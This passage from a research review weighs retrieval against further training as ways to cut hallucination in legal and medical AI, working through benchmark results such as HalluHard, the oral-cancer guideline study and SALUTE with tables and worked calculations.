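The comparison is not fully independent, because some of the researchers had helped develop STARA. After finding mistakes in the government's survey, they raised STARA's accuracy to 92% but did not correct the commercial tools' scores. In a sample of three questions, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms were correct. If the same share were correct across all the questions, Westlaw's accuracy would rise by about 4 points and still be far below STARA's. Westlaw's tool also limited each query to 300 characters, so the researchers gave it less explanation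 of each question than they gave the other tools.

Neither test measures how often the current general research products hallucinate. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters had experienced attorneys review CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks, but Alexander works for the company and the tasks are its own.

One court case shows that the problem has not disappeared, though not how often it occurs. In April 2026, a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer for a brief prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments.

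### Citations from web search

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of retrieval more directly by testing the same models with and without web search. Their test, HalluHard, has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from the set that Magesh and colleagues built. The model being tested must cite a source for each factual claim. After each of its first two replies, a second language model asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three rounds.

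For law, research and medicine, the researchers used 100 conversations per subject and checked up to five claims from each reply, or at most 1,500 claims per model and subject. Their automatic checker fails a claim if the source supports only part of it or if any detail of the citation is wrong. They had compared the checker with human raters only on research questions. For coding, they counted whole replies that contained an invented package or function.

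| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

These rates are per claim, so they can't be compared with the rates for the commercial tools, which are per answer. If each claim had a 33% chance of being wrong, far more than 33% of answers with five claims would contain at least one error.

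Web search cut Opus's hallucination rate on medical guidelines by about two-thirds, but it helped much less in law. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate on legal cases rose by 2.1 points, which is small enough to be chance, so the safest conclusion is that search did not help it there. The amount of reasoning mattered more. Without search, GPT-5.2's legal hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no extended reasoning to 33.5% at the default setting and 25.7% at the highest.

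Fan and colleagues do not explain why law differs. One possible reason is that the models already knew more of the law these questions covered, since their error rates without search were much lower than for medicine or research. Search would then have had fewer gaps to fill, and the remaining errors may have come from misreading cases, as errors in Westlaw's tool often did.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how many claims had a faulty reference. Since either kind of failure counts as a hallucination, subtracting the reference failures from the hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real, correctly identified source that does not support them:

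| Model | Faulty reference | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the faulty references for both models. It halved Opus's unsupported claims but left GPT-5.2-thinking's almost unchanged, so nearly all of GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement on research questions came from citing papers that exist.

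The way search works may explain the difference. A page of search results shows titles and addresses, so the model only has to copy them to give a correct reference, but it has to open the source and read the relevant part to report the content correctly. The models in this test could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs.

Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT more often cited research papers. Opus may therefore have scored better partly because it cited sources that are easier to read. A lawyer could not do the same, because a court expects the statute or the judgment itself.

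Web search also differs from a curated knowledge base. On the open web, a model may find a blog post about a repealed rule, while a legal publisher can mark a case as overruled and supply the full judgment. HalluHard's results therefore don't predict what a hospital or law firm would get from searching its own documents. But the commercial legal tools, which searched curated collections, also cited real sources for claims those sources did not support.

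### When no retrieved authority is right

All the models in HalluHard date from 2025. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested newer models on a narrower task that resembles the last step of legal retrieval. Each of 5,314 questions shows a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case. The model has to pick the earlier case's holding from five similar candidates, or answer that none fits. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with one from another case, so "none" was the correct answer.

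| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Answered "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |

A model is in much the same position when a search engine returns the closest passages, however poor the match, and these results suggest that it will often cite one of them anyway. But Demir used low reasoning settings and included none of the companies' strongest models. The candidates were also single sentences, so a system that read the full judgments might do better.

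Demir then added a second, very cheap model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The system accepted Gemini's answer only if the second model chose the same option, and otherwise sent the question to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but unnecessary reviews, in which the right holding had been available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. If it is k times as bad, the total cost per 100 questions is

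without the check: 18.4k + 3.0

with the check: 9.4k + 12.7

The check is worthwhile once k is above about 1.1. In practice k is surely much higher, because a wrong citation can lead to a court sanction, while an unnecessary review takes a lawyer only as long as looking something up.

### Whether citations help readers catch errors

A citation lets readers check a claim, but it can also make an unsupported claim look reliable. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether readers open the source.

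The test of fifty-state surveys shows how useful citations can be to people who check them. STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that contradicted the government's survey. Each answer cited a statute, so Afane and colleagues could read the law. They found that STARA was right in 135 cases, where the government's lawyers had missed the law. Without the citations, the researchers would probably have counted all 181 answers as errors. But citations didn't help with the 69 laws that STARA missed, because it had no statute to cite for them.

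Those reviewers were researchers who set out to check every disputed answer, which lawyers under time pressure do not always do. Demir cites a public database that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. The database covers all kinds of AI tools and includes only errors that somebody noticed. It probably undercounts unsupported claims in particular, because an opponent can find out with a quick search that a case does not exist but has to read a real case to find out that it does not support the claim.

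Lawyers who use these tools describe the same difficulty. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, a 2025 interview study of public defenders, one participant had asked the Westlaw and Lexis tools questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answers sounded reasonable, but the lawyer read the cited cases and found that the tools had often misstated their content. Other participants said that misleading summaries were harder to detect than obviously wrong citations.

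A product's design can make checking even harder. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the system adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad authorities out of the answer leaves the bad rule in and removes the citation that would have alerted the reader to it.

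None of this evidence isolates the effect of citations. Doing so would require giving two groups of lawyers the same answers, some of them wrong, with citations for only one group, and recording how many errors each group catches and how long it takes. Time matters because, as Magesh and colleagues point out, a lawyer who checks every claim and citation by hand loses much of the time that the tool was supposed to save.

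## Evidence from medicine

Retrieval is the most widely studied remedy for hallucination in healthcare AI, according to the 2026 review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*. Medicine therefore offers the most tests of the fourth premise, that the answer is true and the passage supports it. Many of these studies ran the same model with and without retrieval, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial legal product. The effects of retrieval ranged from nearly eliminating hallucination to slightly reducing accuracy.

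### A pooled odds ratio of 1.35

The most quoted favourable figure comes from a meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright (2025), who pooled studies comparing language models with and without retrieval on clinical tasks. Their odds ratio was 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.53. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. If p₀ is the accuracy without retrieval and p₁ the accuracy with it, the odds ratio is

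OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly on its own, which is odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.35 gives odds of 2.025, or an accuracy of 2.025/3.025 = 66.9%. The ends of the confidence interval would give 64.1% and 69.7%. A model that starts at 90% would rise only to 92.4%. Misreading 1.35 as "35% more correct answers" would put the first model at 81%, a gain about three times the real one.

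The pooled studies cover very different tasks. One tested Almanac, a system that answers questions from several medical specialties. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* (Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues, 2026) lists hepatology, oncology, neurology and ophthalmology among the fields in which meta-analyses have found a benefit. An average over such different tasks is a weak guide for a particular hospital. The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about that average, and a single system's result can fall well outside it.

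### Small collections built for the task

*Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 11B, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, with and without retrieval. The model answered 100 invented consultations about iodine-based contrast agents, which make vessels and organs visible on CT scans. A radiologist who did not know which system had written each reply checked it for hallucinations, defined as clinically incorrect or guideline-inconsistent statements that could change a patient's treatment. Hallucinations appeared in eight of the 100 replies without retrieval and in none with it. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, for example, the model suggested 5 to 10 mL of contrast agent without retrieval and a weight-based dose of 22.5 to 30 mL with it.

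Zero errors in 100 replies is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, because a system with that rate would make no errors in 100 replies about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The search was also easy, since the knowledge base had only 66 entries averaging 337 characters, and all of them would have fitted in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the entries as questions and answers, and two radiologists revised them. Radiologists had also revised the test cases to agree with American and European guidelines, which were among the sources for the entries.

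Three larger commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, produced no hallucinations on the same cases without retrieval, and the radiologist ranked all three above the small model with retrieval. Retrieval therefore stopped the small model from making dangerous errors that the larger models already avoided. This improvement is still useful to a hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company.

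Rao and colleagues report a similar result for questions about liver damage caused by medicines. Their system retrieved text from LiverTox, a US National Institutes of Health reference work with entries on over 1,300 drugs. When a question named a drug, the system searched only that drug's entry, and it found relevant text for all 25 questions. With retrieval, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 3.64 to 4.58 on a five-point scale, and none of the four models hallucinated.

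Telling GPT-4o to refer only to LiverTox, without supplying the text, did not help. It cited LiverTox for ratings that LiverTox does not give, such as a "C" for the likelihood that phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, harms the liver. The actual rating is "A". But Rao and colleagues also counted any statement absent from LiverTox as a hallucination, so a true statement from another textbook would have counted against a model without retrieval.

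### The oral-cancer guideline

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 50 questions with and without access to the 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer from 2021. Of the questions, 22 were about facts, 17 were about the strength of a recommendation or its evidence, 6 were about a clinical decision, and 5 described a patient. Reviewers took the reference answers from the guideline.

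The retrieval system combined semantic search with BM25, reranked the 20 best passages and gave the model five of them, each about 400 tokens long. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the answers without being told which ones had used retrieval. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 against the reference answer. It also flagged an answer as hallucinated if any claim contradicted the reference or established medical knowledge, or included fabricated specifics.

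| Model | Accuracy, no retrieval | Accuracy, retrieval | Hallucinated, no retrieval | Hallucinated, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

Across the five models, hallucinated answers fell from 106 of 250 (42%) to 10 (4%). Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points, with a confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.80. The accuracy gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant, although both models hallucinated far less.

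In a smaller part of the study, Vollmer and colleagues tested the first premise directly by giving DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline, without any search. Its accuracy rose to 4.96 and its hallucinations fell to zero. Nearly all of DeepSeek's errors on these questions therefore came from missing knowledge, which retrieval could in principle supply. The actual search achieved 0.36 of the possible 0.88-point gain, even though the five passages it retrieved included the needed section for 92% of questions.

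Three surgeons were supposed to grade the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Even after the researchers deleted all citations, the surgeons could tell whether an answer had used the guideline 98.5% of the time. Their scores also drifted between rounds, and the accuracy score for a commercial GPT-5 system with the guideline rose from 3.80 in the first to 4.78 in the second. Vollmer and colleagues therefore gave the surgeons' ratings less weight than the automated measures.

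The surgeons' first-round hallucination ratings also differed greatly from the automated judge's. The surgeons flagged 7.3% of answers from the GPT-5 system with the guideline, but only 1.3% from Mistral without it. The judge flagged 36% of Mistral's answers without retrieval. Vollmer and colleagues treat the judge's figures as replacing the earlier ones, but a discrepancy this large is a reason not to take the 42% literally. The judge's scores agreed closely with the surgeons' second-round scores, but this doesn't prove that the judge was unbiased, because the surgeons had recognised the answers.

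Two features of the test probably enlarged the difference. The prompt asked every model to state recommendation grades where possible, and a model without the guideline can often only guess them. Answers without retrieval also averaged 484 words, compared with 264 for answers with retrieval, which gave them more room for mistakes. Adjusting for length reduced the accuracy gain to 0.48 points but left a large drop in hallucination.

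The main result held on new questions. Retrieval reduced hallucinated answers from 32% to 1% on 25 more questions about the same guideline, and from 40% to 4% on 20 questions about a German guideline on jaw damage from certain bone drugs. This is good evidence that retrieval can make answers about a known document much more reliable, but weaker evidence about questions that the document does not answer.

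### Eighteen experts and a broad search

Kim and colleagues tested a harder task, a broad search of the medical literature. Their collection included 23.9 million PubMed articles, 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, guidelines, textbooks and StatPearls. They used 100 questions patients had asked doctors online and 100 modeled on the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered all 200 with and without retrieval, and 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgments on the retrieved passages, citations and answers.

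The experts called a retrieved passage relevant if it at least partly supported a statement that a good answer must contain. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions got no relevant passage. Together, the 16 passages supported 33% of the necessary statements, with 26% for the exam-style questions and 40% for the patients' questions. The long case histories in the exam-style questions may have obscured what was being asked, as the dog and the neighbours did in the tenancy example.

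GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant retrieved passages per question. Relevant passages made up 41% of those it cited, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available. For Llama, these percentages were 43% and 28%.

The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of individual statements that were true fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 points for Llama. An answer contained about 20 statements on average, so even a 2% error rate per statement would leave only 67% of answers (0.98²⁰) free of error if the errors were independent.

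Some mistakes came from the retrieved passages. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character. In another case, GPT-4o initially classified a level of 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin as normal. It changed its answer to abnormal after it was given passages with an upper limit of 25 ng/mL, a limit that did not apply to the case.

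The 6-point fall for GPT-4o is less certain than the weaknesses in the search. It amounts to 12 answers out of 200. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.8 points, so the fall could be chance. The experts also disagreed fairly often about what was true. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

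Agreement among the experts was 0.76 for the relevance of passages but 0.51 for factuality. Each expert graded all four answers to a question, so a strict grader would have been strict with every system. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't remove random errors of judgment. Plain retrieval probably failed to improve these answers, and there is weaker evidence that it made them worse.

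### What filtering and a better query added

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the system. They rewrote each query by having the model answer the question first and using that answer as the search text, much as HyDE does. The share of retrieved passages that their filter classified as relevant rose from 13% to 32%. The filter then removed the rest.

The filter needed fine-tuning. Without it, Llama identified relevant passages with an F1 of 0.52 and GPT-4o with an F1 of 0.44. Fine-tuning Llama on the experts' 3,200 relevance labels raised its F1 to 0.62, but about four in ten of the passages it kept were irrelevant. The improved system also depended on expert labels that most hospitals do not have.

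The table shows Llama's accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with 32 passages per question:

| Question set | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Filter and rewritten query |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical subjects | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

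The largest gain was 12 points, on MedMCQA, and plain retrieval accounted for 9.2 of them. The repairs mattered most on MedQA, where they turned a loss into a gain. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It gained nothing on the other three sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93%. These results are probably somewhat too high because they are the best from six values of k, chosen on the same questions used for scoring.

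### A guideline that did not help

Retrieving from a narrow, authoritative source does not guarantee an improvement. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on when dentists should give antibiotics to prevent a dangerous heart infection. Its 28 true-or-false questions were based on the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline, which was also the knowledge base for retrieval.

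GPT-4o scored 78.6% both with and without retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with retrieval, though not significantly. When the prompt began by telling the model it was an experienced dentist, GPT-4o and Gemini did slightly better with retrieval, and Claude still did worse. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as a case in which retrieval reduced two models' accuracy, but the results are too uncertain to show this. One question is worth 3.6 percentage points, and the scores without retrieval came from an earlier paper by the group that ran the study, so the models may have changed between the two tests.

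The scoring may also have hidden some of retrieval's benefit, because Rewthamrongsris and colleagues marked uncertain answers and refusals as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 42.1% with retrieval, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model could easily score this low if it declined to answer when the retrieved passages seemed insufficient.

Rewthamrongsris and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Large models had probably learned this well-known guideline in training, so the passages added little. The guideline's main rules on patients and antibiotics are also in tables, which can be hard to retrieve as text.

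Ten dental students also answered the questions with help from DeepSeek Reasoner, the most accurate system when the prompt assigned no role. The five postgraduates' average score rose from 85.0% to 86.4%, and the five undergraduates' fell from 82.9% to 79.3%. Neither change was significant, and both groups took about 70% longer. No group received the guideline itself, so the study can't show whether the students would have done better by reading it.

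### Choosing which websites to search

*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) gave the same models the same questions and changed only where they could search. Three versions of Sonar, from the AI search company Perplexity, answered 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines. They searched either the open web or only the websites of the academy and its journals. Two neurologists graded the answers without knowing which search had produced them.

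| System | Correct, open web | Correct, academy sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence, a service that searches medical literature, answered 82% of questions correctly. Restricting the search therefore made a general product at least as accurate as a medical one. For the two stronger versions, most of the gain came from partly right answers becoming correct, and the share of plainly wrong answers barely changed.

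Sonar's answers were less likely to receive a high grade when they cited news sites, blogs or general health pages, and more likely when they cited the academy. The type of source made no significant difference for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. A capable model may be better at ignoring a poor page, but we can't tell from the citations alone, because a model might also cite blogs when a question is hard.

The restriction gave the system an advantage by identifying the organisation whose advice the questions were about. This advantage is realistic for specialist questions, because a neurologist usually knows where to find the relevant guideline. It would be less realistic for a patient with an unexplained symptom.

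### Correct answers without support

A high accuracy score does not show that the retrieved passages support the answers. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) examined this with 59 questions on US preventive care guidelines. Retrieval raised the accuracy of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B from 35% to 71% and Gemma-2-9B from 33% to 69%. But about a third of the responses scored as faithful to the retrieved passages even though those passages did not contain the reference answer. Sivakumar and colleagues call these lucky guesses. Their automatic check for whether a passage contained the answer may have missed some passages that worded it differently.

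Kim and colleagues found that retrieval alone did not stop Llama, the small model, from inventing sources. Even with 16 passages in the prompt, 38% of its references were to sources outside the retrieved set, and 77% of those could not be found online. About 29% of all Llama's references were therefore unverifiable, compared with about 1% of GPT-4o's.

In the oral-cancer study, citations that matched the retrieved text rose from zero to between 51% (Qwen) and 89% (GPT-5). Qwen hallucinated in only 4% of its answers with retrieval, so many of its answers were apparently accurate but hard for a doctor to trace to the guideline.

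### Why the studies disagree

In a scoping review of retrieval systems in healthcare, Wu notes that differences in evaluation methods limit comparison between studies. Still, several likely causes can be checked against the results.

**The breadth of the collection** is the best-supported explanation for why results differ. Searches of the oral-cancer guideline and LiverTox usually succeeded, but searches of Kim and colleagues' tens of millions of documents often failed. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also found little benefit from large, general collections. The neurology study is stronger evidence than any comparison between papers because it changed only the sources. Accuracy rose by 8 to 18 points. Breadth can't explain the endocarditis result, though, since that collection had only 117 passages.

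Kim and colleagues' results also show why a failed search can do harm. When the search found support for a necessary statement and Llama cited it, Llama's coverage of such statements was 6.4 points higher than without retrieval. When the search found no support, coverage was 6.5 points lower. Leaving aside support that the model overlooked, let c be the share of necessary statements that the system finds and uses. The overall change is then

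6.4c − 6.5(1 − c)

This is positive only if c is above about 50%. For GPT-4o, whose coverage rose by 3.5 points in one case and fell by 2.1 in the other, the threshold is about 38%. The search supported only 33% of the necessary statements, and the models overlooked some of that support. If a search found the needed section for 92% of questions, its rate would be well above either threshold. The effects may differ in other systems, but the calculation shows how retrieval could help a model with one collection and hurt the same model with another.

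Retrieval is more likely to succeed when the questions are written from the knowledge base, because the knowledge base always contains the answer. The researchers wrote questions this way for the oral-cancer, endocarditis and neurology tests, and the hepatologists chose theirs partly to test retrieval from LiverTox. Kim and colleagues took their questions from patients and exam preparation, and nobody had checked that the collection could answer them. The favourable studies therefore come closer to measuring how well retrieval works when the document covers the question, but a hospital also needs to know how often it does.

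Overlap can be harder to notice when the collection holds past cases. Yuan and colleagues had language models infer where in the brain a seizure began, using similar cases with known answers as examples. A simple program that used no language model and copied the answer of the closest case scored 55.7 out of 100. Its score fell to 49.0 when the researchers excluded cases from the same publication or with identical descriptions, so part of the original score had come from near-duplicates.

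The benefit of retrieval also depends on **what the model already knows**, which a general ranking of models predicts poorly. On the 50 oral-cancer questions, retrieval closed 37% of GPT-5's gap to a perfect score and 59% of Mistral's. On the 25 additional questions, it closed 70% of GPT-5's gap and 72% of Mistral's, and GPT-5's gain was statistically significant. A strong model can still lack the details of a particular national guideline. Retrieval also does not always help a weaker model. Plain retrieval lowered Llama's accuracy from 49.4% to 45.8% on the full set from which Kim and colleagues drew their exam-style questions.

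The outcome measured can change the size of the result and sometimes its direction. Wada and colleagues counted only errors that could affect treatment, while Kim and colleagues counted an answer as faulty if any one of its statements was false. A strict answer format can also distort a comparison. Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) report in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* that retrieval raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on Swedish medical exam questions from 52% to 66%. But they marked an answer wrong if it left out the option's letter. The much smaller Gemma-2-9B scored 61% without retrieval, so some of Gemini's gain may have come from following the format more often.

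### Newer models and newer guidelines

Much of this evidence concerns GPT-4o and Llama models from 2024. Kim and colleagues tested two answering models, both from that period, so their percentages may not hold for current products. Newer models may pick out relevant passages better, but they can't use a passage that the search missed.

The few tests of later models suggest that retrieval still helps. In July 2026, Vollmer and colleagues found that retrieval cut GPT-5's hallucinated answers on the oral-cancer guideline from 28% to 4%. In Fan and colleagues' test, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucinations on medical guidelines by about two-thirds. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* covers 25 models, including GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3. Its system breaks a question into possible diagnoses and searches a radiology reference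 for evidence on each. This consistently improved diagnostic accuracy. None of these comparisons includes a flagship model released in 2026.

The tests also leave out guidelines published after a model's training ended, where retrieval should help most. The oral-cancer and endocarditis guidelines both date from 2021, so every model in those studies could have learned their contents in training. Questions about guidelines too recent for a model to have learned would probably show a larger gain from retrieval, provided that the search finds the new version and not the one it replaced.

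## Retrieval compared with further training

Retrieval can give a model the text of a tenancy statute, but it doesn't change the skill and habits with which the model reads it. Further training can change those habits and add new facts to the model's weights. Because training also carries risks that leaving the weights unchanged avoids, the choice between the two methods depends on what the model lacks.

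### What each method can change

When a model retrieves a fact from a passage, people can update the fact by replacing the passage and can read the passage to see where the fact came from. A model that learned the thirty-day deposit deadline in training keeps that figure until someone trains it again, and its answer does not show where the figure came from.

Training takes several forms, which teach different things:

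- **Continued pre-training** has the model predict the next token of texts from the field, such as manuals or judgments. It exposes the model to the field's vocabulary and facts.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** uses questions paired with good answers. It can teach an answer format, a way of reasoning through a case, or when to abstain.
- **Preference training** uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the better kind of answer more likely.

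Fine-tuning can have a large effect on abstention. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, half of which it could not answer beforehand. When they trained it on the right answers, it answered every test question and got 43.0% right. When they replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know", it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from 43 to about 36, but wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22. Abstaining at random would have removed about three right answers for every four wrong ones. The model trained to abstain lost only about one right answer for every five wrong ones, so it had learned to identify many of the questions it could not answer.

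### An early win for retrieval

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first direct comparisons in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, using three open models with 7 billion parameters each. They either continued each model's pre-training on Wikipedia articles or let it retrieve up to five passages from the same articles. One test had 910 multiple-choice questions about American events from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Guessing would score 25% on this test.

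| Model | Neither | Retrieval | Training | Training with ten paraphrases | Paraphrase training and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval did much better than further training, and combining the two did worse than retrieval alone. On exam questions in five subjects, including anatomy and prehistory, retrieval beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons, but by a smaller margin. The exam results are slightly biased towards retrieval because they use the number of retrieved passages that worked best for each model and subject.

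The paraphrases helped because a model can memorise a sentence and still fail to answer a question that words the same fact differently. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases of each passage.

The current-events test suited retrieval unusually well because GPT-4 had written each question from a passage in the search index, so the index always contained the answer. The study also left out supervised fine-tuning, which might have taught the models to use the text they had been trained on.

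### What training can damage

The weights that training adjusts also hold older facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that their model learned unfamiliar facts slowly and that, as it did, it got more questions wrong on other facts. They treated accuracy on such questions, asked without documents, as a proxy for hallucination. A simple equation described the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

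K is the share of the training set made up of familiar facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the share made up of unfamiliar facts it has learned to answer. If half the set is familiar, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% when the model learns only that half and 36.4% when it learns the other half as well. Measured accuracy fell by about the same amount, from 43.0% to 38.8%. Stopping the training early avoided the loss, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

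Training on half-known facts also reduced accuracy. In one experiment, Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on facts it had occasionally answered correctly before. With long training, its accuracy on facts it had reliably known fell from 95.0% to 73.5%.

One explanation is that training on unfamiliar answers teaches a model to guess, but a later study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), points to a different main cause. The study counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. After a small Qwen model was trained on 8,000 familiar and 8,000 unfamiliar facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell from 93% to 78%. Training on familiar facts alone caused no such drop.

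The researchers then taught the model invented facts. When the new names resembled real ones, the model forgot more as the number of facts grew. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A general habit of guessing should have caused similar errors in both cases, so interference between similar facts is the better explanation. Statutes closely resemble other statutes, and drug entries resemble other drug entries, so both are probably vulnerable to this interference, but the study did not test them.

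Kaplan and colleagues also found a remedy, self-distillation. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = error on the training examples + λ × difference from an earlier copy's predictions

The earlier copy has learned the question format but none of the new facts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Forgetting is therefore a weaker argument against training than it was in 2023, at least for models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the sizes tested. A builder also has to check for other losses. For example, *FineTuneBench* (2024) cites evidence that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training.

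### SALUTE: defence knowledge

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for training. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base in all three ways, using American military doctrine, government documents and defence news. Their test has 2,638 open questions, graded from 0 to 100 by another language model, and 973 multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they gave the ordinary Qwen3-8B three passages per question, found by hybrid search.

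| System | Open questions | Multiple choice | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.21 | 77.28% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieval | 60.39 | 80.88% | 3.94 |
| Salute-LLM, the trained model | 64.51 | 86.02% | 0.37 |

Retrieval helped on both measures, but the trained model scored 4.12 and 5.14 points higher still and answered about ten times as fast. All the training took roughly 166 GPU-hours (hours on one specialised processor), which is low compared with early estimates for fine-tuning large models.

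The researchers wrote the test questions from 1,200 passages, then left those passages out of the search index so that the system could not look up the answers. They also kept them out of the training data, but the exclusion hurts retrieval more. Retrieval can return only related passages, while a trained model can still apply terms and principles it learned from thousands of other texts. It is like testing a search for the deposit deadline after removing the deposit statute from the library. In practice, an army or a hospital would put the governing document in the index.

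The result is therefore weak evidence about questions that a document in the collection answers, and better evidence about questions that no available document covers directly. Ovadia and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which both methods had the source passages, and retrieval performed better.

Some of Salute-LLM's advantage also came from style. The same automated process produced its 255,000 training questions and the test. Tulu-3-8B, an open model with no special defence training, scored 60.83 on the open questions, slightly above Qwen3-8B with retrieval, but its 63.00% on multiple choice was the lowest of all the models tested. The open-question score evidently depends heavily on how a model writes, and Salute-LLM's training included much of Tulu's general-purpose data.

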